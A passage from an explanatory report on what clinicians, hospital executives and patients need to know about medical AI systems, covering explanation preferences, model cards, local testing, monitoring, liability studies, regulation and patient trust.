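Six of the Australian participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. A nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease.

Time pressure limits how much explanation clinicians can use. An emergency doctor whom Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed about ECGs said he wanted "to know less" because he was already overwhelmed. Emergencies can be both complex and urgent, so clinicians may not have time to read an explanation in the cases where it would help most.

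Rahman and colleagues offer limited evidence for the usual view, which they share, that junior staff need more explanation, partly to learn from it, while senior staff use the AI to confirm what they already think. Only two of their 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three had less than ten years' experience. A junior doctor in the ECG study better illustrates why junior staff may need explanations. The machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack, on a trace where she could see no sign of one, and she was terrified. Marking the part of the trace that led to the diagnosis would have given her something to check or to show a senior colleague.

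Because needs vary, participants in several studies asked for a short explanation on the screen, with more detail on request. Eight of the 15 heart failure professionals wanted to combine explanation types. One proposed showing the bar chart by default and the counterfactuals after a click.

Explanations that show more detail on request suit busy clinicians, but they work only if the clinician realises that a case needs a closer look. Clinicians are unlikely to open the detail when a wrong prediction looks routine, so a fact that should change the decision, such as "this patient is younger than anyone in the training data", belongs on the first screen.

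### Is accuracy enough?

Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service, including emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists and GPs, between December 2023 and April 2024. Most distrusted the automatic readings that ECG machines already print, and one said that students learn to ignore them. Yet the clinicians were optimistic about future AI, and most didn't mind not understanding how it reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate.

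A few disagreed because they thought explanations would reveal an algorithm's weaknesses or help them show patients that they understood their machines. One of the Dutch clinicians gave another reason for wanting to understand the AI, asking how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision that was "not your own thought". This concern is separate from legal liability, and high accuracy wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

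The two sides agree on more than it seems, because the majority's view applies only if the AI is accurate. No system is equally accurate for everyone, so a doctor who cares only about accuracy still has to ask whether the system is accurate for patients like this one. To answer that, the doctor needs facts about the system, such as who was in the test data and how well it performed on them. The two sides still disagree about whether each output also needs its own explanation.

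What clinicians need from an explanation may depend on what they can check without help. A cardiologist can read an ECG herself and compare her reading with the AI's, but she can't verify from seven blood values that a patient's risk is 83%, and the outcome that would confirm or refute the prediction hasn't happened yet. An explanation at least lets her see whether the model relied on a value she knows is misleading, such as a result from a spoiled blood sample.

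Even in the ECG study, clinicians liked coloured displays that marked the parts of the trace the AI had used. One said that a highlighted area "automatically adds weight" to the conclusion, but colour would add the same weight to a wrong conclusion. Another clinician worried that highlighting one area would make doctors neglect the rest.

### What large surveys add

Interviews with a dozen or two people can uncover needs but can't establish how common they are. For *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), the publisher Elsevier surveyed doctors and nurses and found that 49% used AI for work. Rai's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that only 37% of the 2,757 respondents, who came from 118 countries, called AI tools trustworthy. Trust ranged from 19% in the United States to 54% in Japan.

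TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 57% of the doctors and 41% of the nurses used AI for work, and that 42% of the nurses found it trustworthy. Elsevier seems to have weighted the two professions equally, because the overall figure for AI use, 49%, is halfway between theirs even though three-quarters of the respondents were doctors. If it weighted the trust figures the same way, only about 32% of the doctors found AI trustworthy, which would mean that they used AI more than the nurses did but trusted it less.

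This makes more sense given that much of the use has little to do with diagnosis. Among those who used AI for work, 56% often or always used general tools such as ChatGPT, for tasks like searching the medical literature. Similarly, in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US doctors surveyed used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. A doctor's opinion of "AI tools" in general is therefore a poor guide to her opinion of an ECG system.

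Clinicians in both surveys said what would increase their confidence in AI or make it easier to adopt. In the American survey, 88% of doctors called evidence of safety and effectiveness important, and 92% wanted more education and training on AI. Elsevier's respondents wanted tools that were easy to use (64%), comprehensive (63%), safe (62%), transparent (61%) and based on good evidence (60%). These five percentages are so close that a designer can't tell which qualities clinicians would give up to get others. For example, clinicians may want a tool to be both comprehensive and easy to use, but adding information to a screen usually makes it harder to read.

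### Preferences and decisions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) recorded which explanations clinicians liked and whether they agreed with the AI. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients. For each patient, they saw the AI's prediction of whether the person needed to be in hospital, with three types of explanation. Like the German cardiologists, they preferred feature attributions.

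The doctors knew that some predictions would be wrong, and half were, but they still agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

The result shows that doctors can clearly prefer one kind of explanation and still accept most of the wrong predictions that come with it. It doesn't show that the explanations misled them, because there was no comparison group without explanations. The correct predictions also came first, which may have built the doctors' trust, and "wrong" meant only that the hospital had made a different decision during the pandemic. Only experiments that compare decisions with and without an explanation can show whether it helps.

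Interviews are better at finding faults that a designer can fix before such an experiment, like the table that six people mistook for a series of measurements. They predict less reliably what clinicians will want after months of use. Eight of the 15 participants in the heart failure study had never used AI at work, and none of the 14 in the intensive care study had used AI-driven decision support. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool, but they interviewed each person about a prototype and didn't follow anyone over time. To test that conclusion, a hospital could log how often staff open the explanations in their first week and six months later, and check whether staff still catch as many of the system's mistakes.

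## What do executives need before and after they buy a system?

An executive's decisions about a system, from buying it to switching it off, aren't about a particular patient, so a saliency map of one ECG is of little use to her. She needs facts about the system as a whole. Once it is running, she also needs facts about what it does in her own hospital, which no developer can supply in advance.

### What developers ask and what hospitals ask

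For *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) followed a Nordic start-up for six months while it built LungX, a system that reads chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients to help hospitals plan intensive care. LungX looks for six abnormalities, counts how many of 12 lung zones show signs of disease, and gives each patient a low, medium or high priority.

The developers wanted to know whether the model was accurate enough and whether they could rely on the data. The AUC on test data was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, but the company dropped two of the six abnormalities because the model didn't detect them reliably. Some of the training images came from public collections that often didn't record which scanner was used, so a hospital that asked how the system performs on its own scanner might not get an answer.

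The company's clinical operations officer expected hospitals to ask about problems that a higher AUC would not solve. A hospital may be unable to use a new system because its whole region has bought a different product. It may also have no use for the system if it needs to tell apart different conditions from the ones the system separates. The chief executive also called it "extremely important" to understand who would be liable for decisions.

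Gerlings and colleagues interviewed seven employees of the start-up and nobody from a hospital, so these are a supplier's ideas of what hospitals want to know. They are still useful to a buyer because they show what a supplier may have left for the hospital to decide. For example, each clinic using LungX decides how to rank the abnormalities by severity. The ranking affects patients' priority, so two hospitals with the same system could put the same patient in different places in the queue. Choosing the ranking is a clinical decision, even though it looks like a setup option, and someone at the hospital has to be responsible for it.

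### What a model card leaves out

The table below is a model card for the Brazilian ECG quality system, based on the details and figures that Lucic and colleagues published. The right-hand column lists what an executive would still have to find out.

| Entry | What the card can state | What the executive still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Flags ECGs too poor to read, so that technicians can repeat them | Do technicians have time to repeat them? |
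| **Machines** | Two types of ECG machine | Which machines do our clinics have, and when will we replace them? |
| **Data** | 10,000 ECGs, half of them unreadable; few patients over 80 | How many of our patients are over 80, and how well does it work for them? |
| **Test results** | 97% of flags correct when half the ECGs are unreadable | How many of our ECGs are unreadable? |
| **Results in clinics** | Catches 42% of unreadable ECGs; 68% of flags correct | What are these figures in each of our clinics? |
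| **Weaknesses** | Misses more than half of unreadable ECGs | Will technicians stop checking by eye? |
| **Responsibility** | No entry | Who answers for a missed recording, and who can switch the system off? |

The 97% entry is the most likely to mislead a buyer. If one supplier quotes a figure like this from a balanced test set and a competitor quotes 68% from real clinics, the first system looks much better even if the two are identical.

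A buyer can avoid this by asking for two other figures: the share of bad recordings the system catches and the share of good recordings it wrongly flags. For the ECG system, these are 42% and roughly 1.5%. They depend less on how common bad recordings are, so the buyer can use them to estimate how often the system's flags would be correct locally. In a clinic where 15% of recordings are unreadable, about 83% of flags would be correct. In a clinic with excellent technicians, where only 2% are unreadable, about 36% would be.

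### Testing on local patients

These estimates assume that the system detects bad recordings equally well everywhere, which may be false if a clinic has older machines or sicker patients. The hospital can check this by running the system on its own recordings without showing anyone the output, while doctors label the same recordings independently.

The test needs more recordings than many buyers would expect. To estimate what share of bad recordings the system catches, within ten percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 94 bad recordings. If 7.5% of its recordings are bad, doctors have to label about 1,250 recordings to find that many.

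Results for subgroups need far more data. If one patient in 20 is over 80, a sample of 1,250 recordings would include only about five bad recordings from that group, too few to learn much about how the system performs for them. To get a result for the over-80s as precise as the overall one, the hospital would have to collect about 25,000 recordings. A large hospital might be able to pick 1,250 recordings of over-80s from its archive instead, but a small clinic would have to pool its results with others or ask the supplier for results for this group. Until it has those results, the clinic can tell technicians to treat the system's output for these patients as untested.

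### Where to allow use

Approving a system for "the hospital" is too broad, because the same output can help one group of staff and harm another. LungX's product owner thought radiologists needed little help finding common abnormalities, whereas junior doctors in an emergency department might benefit a lot. But one of the people who labelled the company's X-rays worried that less experienced doctors would trust LungX too much to get a second opinion. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, student radiographers lost more accuracy than qualified staff when the AI was wrong, which gives some support to this worry.

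An executive should approve a particular use, specifying the staff, patients, machines and purpose. She might let junior doctors use a system like LungX at night if a radiologist reads every X-ray the next morning. The radiology department could use only the severity score, which some radiologists were already working out by hand for intensive care doctors.

### Asking the hospital's own people

Staff and patients may have different conditions for accepting each use. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geneva University Hospitals tried to identify these conditions. The hospital chose a panel of 31 people from 44 applicants, including 11 health professionals, four software developers, four administrators, six patient, parent and carer representatives, and three medical students. The panel met for six workshops of about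 an hour, each attended by 20 to 29 people.

The order of the workshops is the part that another hospital could most easily copy:

1. Participants wrote down what they liked, disliked and wanted to know about AI, before anyone had given them a list of options.
2. They sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory, ignoring whether each was feasible.
3. They rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in each of five uses.
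4. They repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do.
5. Lawyers answered the questions that had come up.
6. Participants voted on specific ways to meet the requirements.

A questionnaire before the first workshop shows why it was sensible to start without a list. Of 29 respondents, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important.

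In the second workshop, 84% rated the ability to ask for human review of an automated decision essential, far more than any other requirement. Explaining the factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence each got 68%. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people voted, so 84% would be 21 people.

In the fourth workshop, participants instead rated the minimum level of each requirement they would accept, from 1 to 10. Human review no longer came first, averaging 8.2 compared with 8.7 for the model's confidence and 8.6 for the factors behind an output. Reports on performance and bias, which only 32% had called essential, averaged 8.1. A hospital that had run only the card-sorting exercise might have put these reports near the bottom of its list, although its executives can't monitor a system without them.

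The amount of transparency that people required rose with the depth of the AI's involvement in care:

| Use | Average minimum transparency (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that informs patients | 6.5 |
| Tool that summarises documents for clinicians | 7.2 |
| Triage | 7.4 |
| Diagnosis | 7.7 |
| Treatment recommendation | 7.7 |

Most of the rise is between the chatbot and the tools for clinicians, and the scores for diagnosis and treatment are almost identical. Human review scored highest for triage (9.0), where participants also saw the most risk. For an executive choosing a triage system, that result is more useful than the averages.

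The briefing made no detectable difference. Average scores for the five uses rose by at most 0.25 points, while individual answers to the same question typically varied by two to four points. The workshops had too few people to rule out a modest effect, and four participants didn't join until the fourth workshop. Bjelogrlic and colleagues add that a longer course might have had an effect. But a hospital shouldn't count on a 20-minute talk to make staff content with less information.

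In the last workshop, participants accepted 79 of 151 proposed solutions as they stood and rejected two outright. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, although this seems an obvious way to be transparent. Participants also doubted that the hospital could provide a human contact in the most serious situations, when patients might most want one.

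This evidence all comes from one panel of volunteers, who were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The results are stated preferences, so they don't show what information would lead anyone to rely on AI more appropriately. Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer the method for reuse and warn against generalising from the numbers. The panel included administrators, but the published list doesn't mention any executives, so executives would still have to work out their own requirements.

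### What to monitor

#### Workload

An executive can use a system's accuracy figures to estimate how much work it will create. Suppose a network of clinics records 4,000 ECGs a day and the quality system performs as it did in Brazil. Technicians would get about 188 flags a day, of which about 60 would be wrong. If repeating a recording takes five minutes, the flags would create nearly 16 hours of work a day across the network, including five hours spent on recordings that were fine. In return, about 128 patients would avoid a second journey. Most executives would accept that, but they should know about the 16 hours before promising that the system will save time.

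#### Override rates

Hospitals can easily count how often staff overrule a system, but the count is of little use unless they also know which of the system's answers were right. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and staff overrule it 100 times, a rate of 10%. If they overrule exactly the wrong answers, all 1,000 final decisions are right, but if they overrule only right answers, 800 are.

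To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to check a sample of the outputs that staff accepted as well as a sample of those they overruled. The accepted outputs are easier to overlook because nobody complained about them, but they are where over-reliance would show up.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 10% to 2% in a busy winter, the system may have improved, but more likely staff no longer have time to disagree with it.

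#### Drift

A system's performance can get worse while the software stays the same, because the patients, machines or working practices around it change. This is called drift, and a daily count of flags is an easy way to look for it. In the Brazilian clinics, the system flagged about 4.7% of recordings. If that rose to 10% in the week a clinic installed a new ECG machine, either the recordings had got worse or the system couldn't read the new machine's output properly. A technician could find out which by looking at a few dozen recordings.

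The number of recordings a system flags can stay steady even as its accuracy falls, because it can miss more bad recordings while wrongly flagging more good ones. The hospital therefore also needs to check the system's results regularly against doctors' judgements.

Monitoring is harder for systems that predict an event, such as the intensive care alert in the study by Rahman and colleagues. If an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient doesn't deteriorate, the record looks the same as after a false alarm. The better staff respond to correct alerts, the less accurate the system will seem. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading the notes to see what staff found and did after each alert.

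### When to stop

Agreeing on a reason to switch a system off is easier before anyone depends on it. For the ECG system, doctors could check 200 unflagged recordings a month. At the performance reported from Brazil, they would find about nine unreadable ones. The hospital could decide to pause the system and investigate if doctors found 16 or more in a month. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance about once in 40 months. A lower limit would reveal problems sooner but cause more false alarms, so executives and clinicians should choose the limit together.

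The supplier may also update the system, which can make the hospital's earlier tests irrelevant. The executive therefore needs advance notice of updates and time to repeat the tests.

Switching a system off is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who perform colonoscopies became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after they began using AI routinely. If the same happened to technicians, a hospital that turned off its quality system could end up with more bad recordings than it had before buying the system. Regular sessions without the AI would show whether staff were losing the skill and give them practice.

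### Who is answerable

LungX's makers all said that the radiologist who wrote the report was responsible for mistakes, because the system was an aid and couldn't itself be liable. The chief technology officer said that if a radiologist passed on the AI's finding without looking at the image, the fault was the radiologist's.

The 2026 review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates four matters that people often confuse: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor the system, and the supplier's duty to keep it accurate and disclose its limits. For example, a radiologist can be responsible for reading an X-ray but not for a software update she didn't know about.

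#### Mock jurors and radiologists

How an executive organises the work can affect how people later judge the clinician. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this with 282 mock jurors in a 2026 *Nature Health* study. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a fictional patient whose brain scan showed bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that dissolves blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage.

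Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53%) in the second.

The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from how careful the radiologist appeared. This doesn't show that a second reading prevents mistakes. More than half the jurors still blamed the radiologist even when the radiologist had done two readings. The study also used only one fictional case, and the benefit might not extend to cases in which the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

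The result also points to a risk for hospitals, because radiologists who expect jurors to punish them for disagreeing with a correct AI have a reason to agree with it whenever they are unsure, even when it is wrong. In an earlier experiment cited in the preprint, telling jurors the AI's error rates could reduce the blame on the radiologist. Local test results may therefore help to defend a clinician who had a good reason to overrule the system, as well as help executives monitor it.

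#### The public and hospitals

People may also blame the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would react if something went wrong with a patient's care. In the first study, of 299 people, the average rating of the hospital's responsibility was 5.8 when an AI had acted alone, 5.1 when a doctor had worked with an AI and 4.7 when a doctor had acted alone. People were also most likely to say they would complain or take legal action when the AI had acted alone.

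The second study, of 602 people, compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. Higher numbers mean a more negative reaction to the hospital.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor alone** | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| **Doctor and AI, interactive** | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| **Doctor and AI, sequential** | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
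| **Doctor and AI, autonomous** | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| **AI alone** | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Adding a doctor made a clear difference only when the doctor and AI worked interactively. In the other two arrangements, reactions did not differ significantly from reactions to an AI acting alone. The Institute of Metabolic Science (2026) at Cambridge, which funded the work, describes the better arrangement as doctors actively collaborating with the AI instead of simply relying on it. The evidence is weaker for legal action, where the difference between interactive work and AI alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

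These are reactions to imagined events, and real complaints depend on many other things, including how the hospital behaves afterwards. Still, the doctor's involvement reduced blame only when it looked substantial, which should concern an executive who plans to put a doctor's name on AI decisions that the doctor has no time to examine. Substantial involvement takes time that the hospital has to pay for.

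### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for both makers and hospitals when a system counts as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to overrule or stop it and staying aware of automation bias.

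Article 26 applies to organisations that use the system. A hospital has to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety, it has to suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices. Some triage software could fit both descriptions, so a buyer should ask the maker in writing which date it is working to.

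#### The United States

The US government has proposed removing a disclosure rule for certified health records software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule requires developers to supply details, called source attributes, about any predictive tool that comes with the software. Officials call these the "AI model card" requirements. The American Hospital Association asked the government to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

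The government published its final rule on 28 October 2026, dropping many of the other changes it had proposed but keeping this one. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, although some provisions start on 1 January 2027.

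Developers still have other duties, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises them to check their obligations under customer contracts, Food and Drug Administration rules where these apply, and anti-discrimination laws. Hospitals can also apply for a voluntary certification in responsible AI use from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance* (Shroff, 2026) says the certification assesses whether a hospital has the governance, monitoring, education and accountability that AI requires. It covers the hospital's procedures, so it doesn't replace testing the particular system.

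An American hospital that wants the information in the old model cards will increasingly have to ask for it in the contract. The best time to ask is before signing, while the supplier could still lose the sale. The contract could require test results by subgroup, access to the logs, notice of updates and the right to switch the system off without penalty if it fails the hospital's own checks.

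## What do patients need to be told?

Patients are usually the last to learn of an AI's output, and they can rarely check it. To decide whether to accept care that depends on it, they need to know that an AI was involved, what its output means for them, who checked it, and how to object or ask for a human decision.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, found that clinicians and patients wanted different things explained because they had different motives. The researchers gave both groups scenarios about managing health and designed an interface for each group. Both groups' choices and comments supported the interfaces, but this is evidence that they liked them and doesn't show how well they understood the explanations.

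### What the output means

Quoting a system's accuracy is a poor way to explain a result. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues argue in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) that most patients can't interpret accuracy metrics and confidence intervals, and that these figures don't show how the AI should affect the decision.

Suppose one person in 100 has a disease. A screening AI catches 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, it flags nine of the ten who are ill and about 50 of the 990 who aren't. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a flagged patient who hears that figure may think she almost certainly has the disease. It would be more useful to tell her that about 15 in 100 people with this result have it, and that a second test will show whether she does.

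Patients don't need to know how the AI works. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness, yet could still explain its risks and benefits. But only a doctor who understands what an AI's output implies can explain it to a patient. When patients use a tool at home, nobody is there to explain the result, so the tool has to relate it to their case.

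### Do patients want to know that AI was used?

Many patients don't know enough about medical AI to ask about it. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients of an American hospital system that serves people with little access to care. Of these, 84% were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease and 40% of AI for predicting illness or death. Only 5% of those invited replied, and 71% of respondents were highly comfortable with technology, so awareness among all patients may be lower.

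Participants in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know what AI contributed to their care and what its limits were. Many wanted this information before anyone used the AI, and one wanted time to think about it before seeing the doctor.

Other patients saw no point in being told. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," though another patient in the study wanted to know so that he could recognise when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some participants in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, expected disclosure to become unnecessary once AI was a normal part of healthcare. A member of the public interviewed for *Radiology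 artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought patients should have a choice while a system was being tested, but not once it was proven.

Clinicians also disagree about whether patients need to be told. Of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result. Doctors in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that compulsory notices would overwhelm patients and add paperwork, and a bioinformatician in the same study asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture.

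The comparison with sutures works for software that sharpens an image, but less well for software that suggests a diagnosis, because a suggestion can change the doctor's mind. A hospital could reasonably tell patients whenever an AI's output contributes to a diagnosis, a treatment or a place in the queue, and cover other uses in a general notice. This would satisfy the prostate patient who wanted to know what influenced his doctor, and add only a sentence to what the other patient is told.

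### Accuracy or explanation?

Researchers have also asked whether people would give up some accuracy to get an explanation. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each brought together 18 members of the public for five days to question expert witnesses, discuss the evidence and vote. The 36 jurors chose between three systems in four situations:

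| | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosing a stroke** | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| **Matching a donor kidney** | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| **Recruiting staff** | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| **Criminal justice** | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came up in. In the scenarios about jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects or challenge a biased decision. The choice of witnesses may have contributed to this difference, since the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the others were experts and people who would use the systems.

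Surveys have found the opposite preference. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2% preferred AI with an understandable decision path to a more accurate AI without one. The share was 80.3% in North America and 62.8% in Asia. The patients were not a random sample, and just over half came from radiology departments.

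In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose repeatedly between imaginary systems that differed in six ways. They estimated that explanation accounted for 27.3% of the six features' total influence on these choices and performance for only 6.6%. Under the usual statistical model for such choices, the published averages imply that about four in five people would choose an AI that matches a doctor in performance and explainability over one that performs significantly better but can't be explained.

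The surveys and juries conflict less than they seem to, because their participants faced different trade-offs. The jurors could get a full explanation only by accepting a system less accurate than an expert. The Danish survey did not include an AI worse than a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues say including one would probably have given performance more weight. In the international survey, even the explainable system had "a high degree of accuracy". Once accuracy reaches a level people consider safe, they seem to care more about other things. The jurors also had five days to consider what an explanation would do for them, whereas survey respondents had minutes.

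A partial explanation may satisfy few people. In the Danish results, an explanation less complete than a doctor's added 0.57 points of utility, the model's measure of preference, over no explanation. One as good as a doctor's added another 1.38 points. A saliency map that shows a patient which parts of an image influenced the AI, but not what it detected there, is probably less complete than a doctor's explanation.

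### Who checked it

The Danes gave the most weight, 46.8%, to having a doctor responsible for the decision. In the international survey, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor deciding, while 6.6% wanted doctors alone and 4.4% wanted AI alone.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much patients value a clinician's presence. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair.

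| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI better than a specialist** | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| **AI as good as a specialist** | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| **AI as good as a general practitioner** | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| **Clinician present** | No clinician | 18.4 |
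| **Representative training data** | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| **Approved by the Food and Drug Administration** | Not approved | 11.1 |
| **Certified by the Mayo Clinic** | Not certified | 11.1 |
| **Certified by the local hospital** | Not certified | 7.8 |

If these effects simply add up, the average person would prefer an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician present (37.5 points) to an AI better than a specialist without one (32.5). This preference isn't evidence that the visit would be safer, because a clinician who overruled correct advice might make the diagnosis worse.

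Human checks matter a lot to patients, so hospitals have to describe them accurately. A leaflet could say "checked by a doctor" whether a radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result or approved the AI's report, but only the first gives the patient an independent opinion. Hospitals also need to tell patients if nobody looked at their scan.

### Why patients under-trust medical AI

Patients are reluctant to use medical AI partly because they expect it to treat them as an average case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) showed this reluctance by offering students a free stress assessment, and 40% signed up when a doctor would perform it but only about a quarter when a computer would. In later experiments, people would pay more to switch from an AI to an equally good human than the other way round, and they responded less to better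 performance when the provider was an AI.

The next experiments tested whether people resist AI because they worry that it can't take account of what is distinctive about a patient, a worry the researchers call uniqueness neglect. Longoni and colleagues report that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when it was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. If people had resisted AI only because they thought it inaccurate, they should have resisted it for other people too.

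Researchers dispute the size of this effect. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed the data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) and found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed otherwise, and that a large enough advantage in accuracy or price could outweigh the reluctance.

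They also republished figures from an experiment in which people chose between providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost. Being automated had an average utility of −29.8 (standard deviation 52.2). If preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the automated provider, all else equal. A hospital that assumes every patient needs reassurance about AI will therefore misjudge many of them.

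In 2021, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a second reason, which is that people think they understand how doctors reach decisions but mostly don't. Their paper, *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, reports five pre-registered experiments with 2,699 participants. In the basic method, participants rated how well they understood a medical decision, explained it step by step, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more after they tried to explain a doctor's decision than after they tried to explain an algorithm's, because they had overestimated their understanding of the doctor's decision.

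This illusion makes AI seem unusually mysterious and makes people less willing to use it. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* reports that patients can't see how either doctors or AI reach their decisions. Short explanations of how the algorithm worked increased people's willingness to use it.

However, they might do the same for a bad algorithm. An explanation such as "the system compares your mole with thousands of others" makes the system easier to picture whether it is right 95% or 60% of the time. A hospital could also overcome the fear of uniqueness neglect by calling its AI "personalised" without changing anything about it. The honest way to address that fear is to tell patients which facts about them the AI used, which it ignored, and whether the doctor considered the ones it ignored. For example, a patient whose athletic heart produces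 an unusual ECG has good reason to ask whether the AI or the doctor took that into account.

### Why people over-trust chatbots

The public hesitates to let a computer replace a doctor but can still trust a chatbot too readily. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 people judged answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers. An older language model wrote the rest, and doctors sorted those into accurate and inaccurate. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They rated even its inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

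Shekar and colleagues' results probably differ from the experiments on resistance because people were judging different things. Longoni and colleagues told people who the provider was and asked whether they wanted that provider. Shekar and colleagues showed people a finished answer, and a fluent answer looks competent even when it is wrong. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment with 1,502 US adults in which the source mattered, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Wrong advice can seem intuitive, such as advice to rest a painful calf when the cause is a blood clot.

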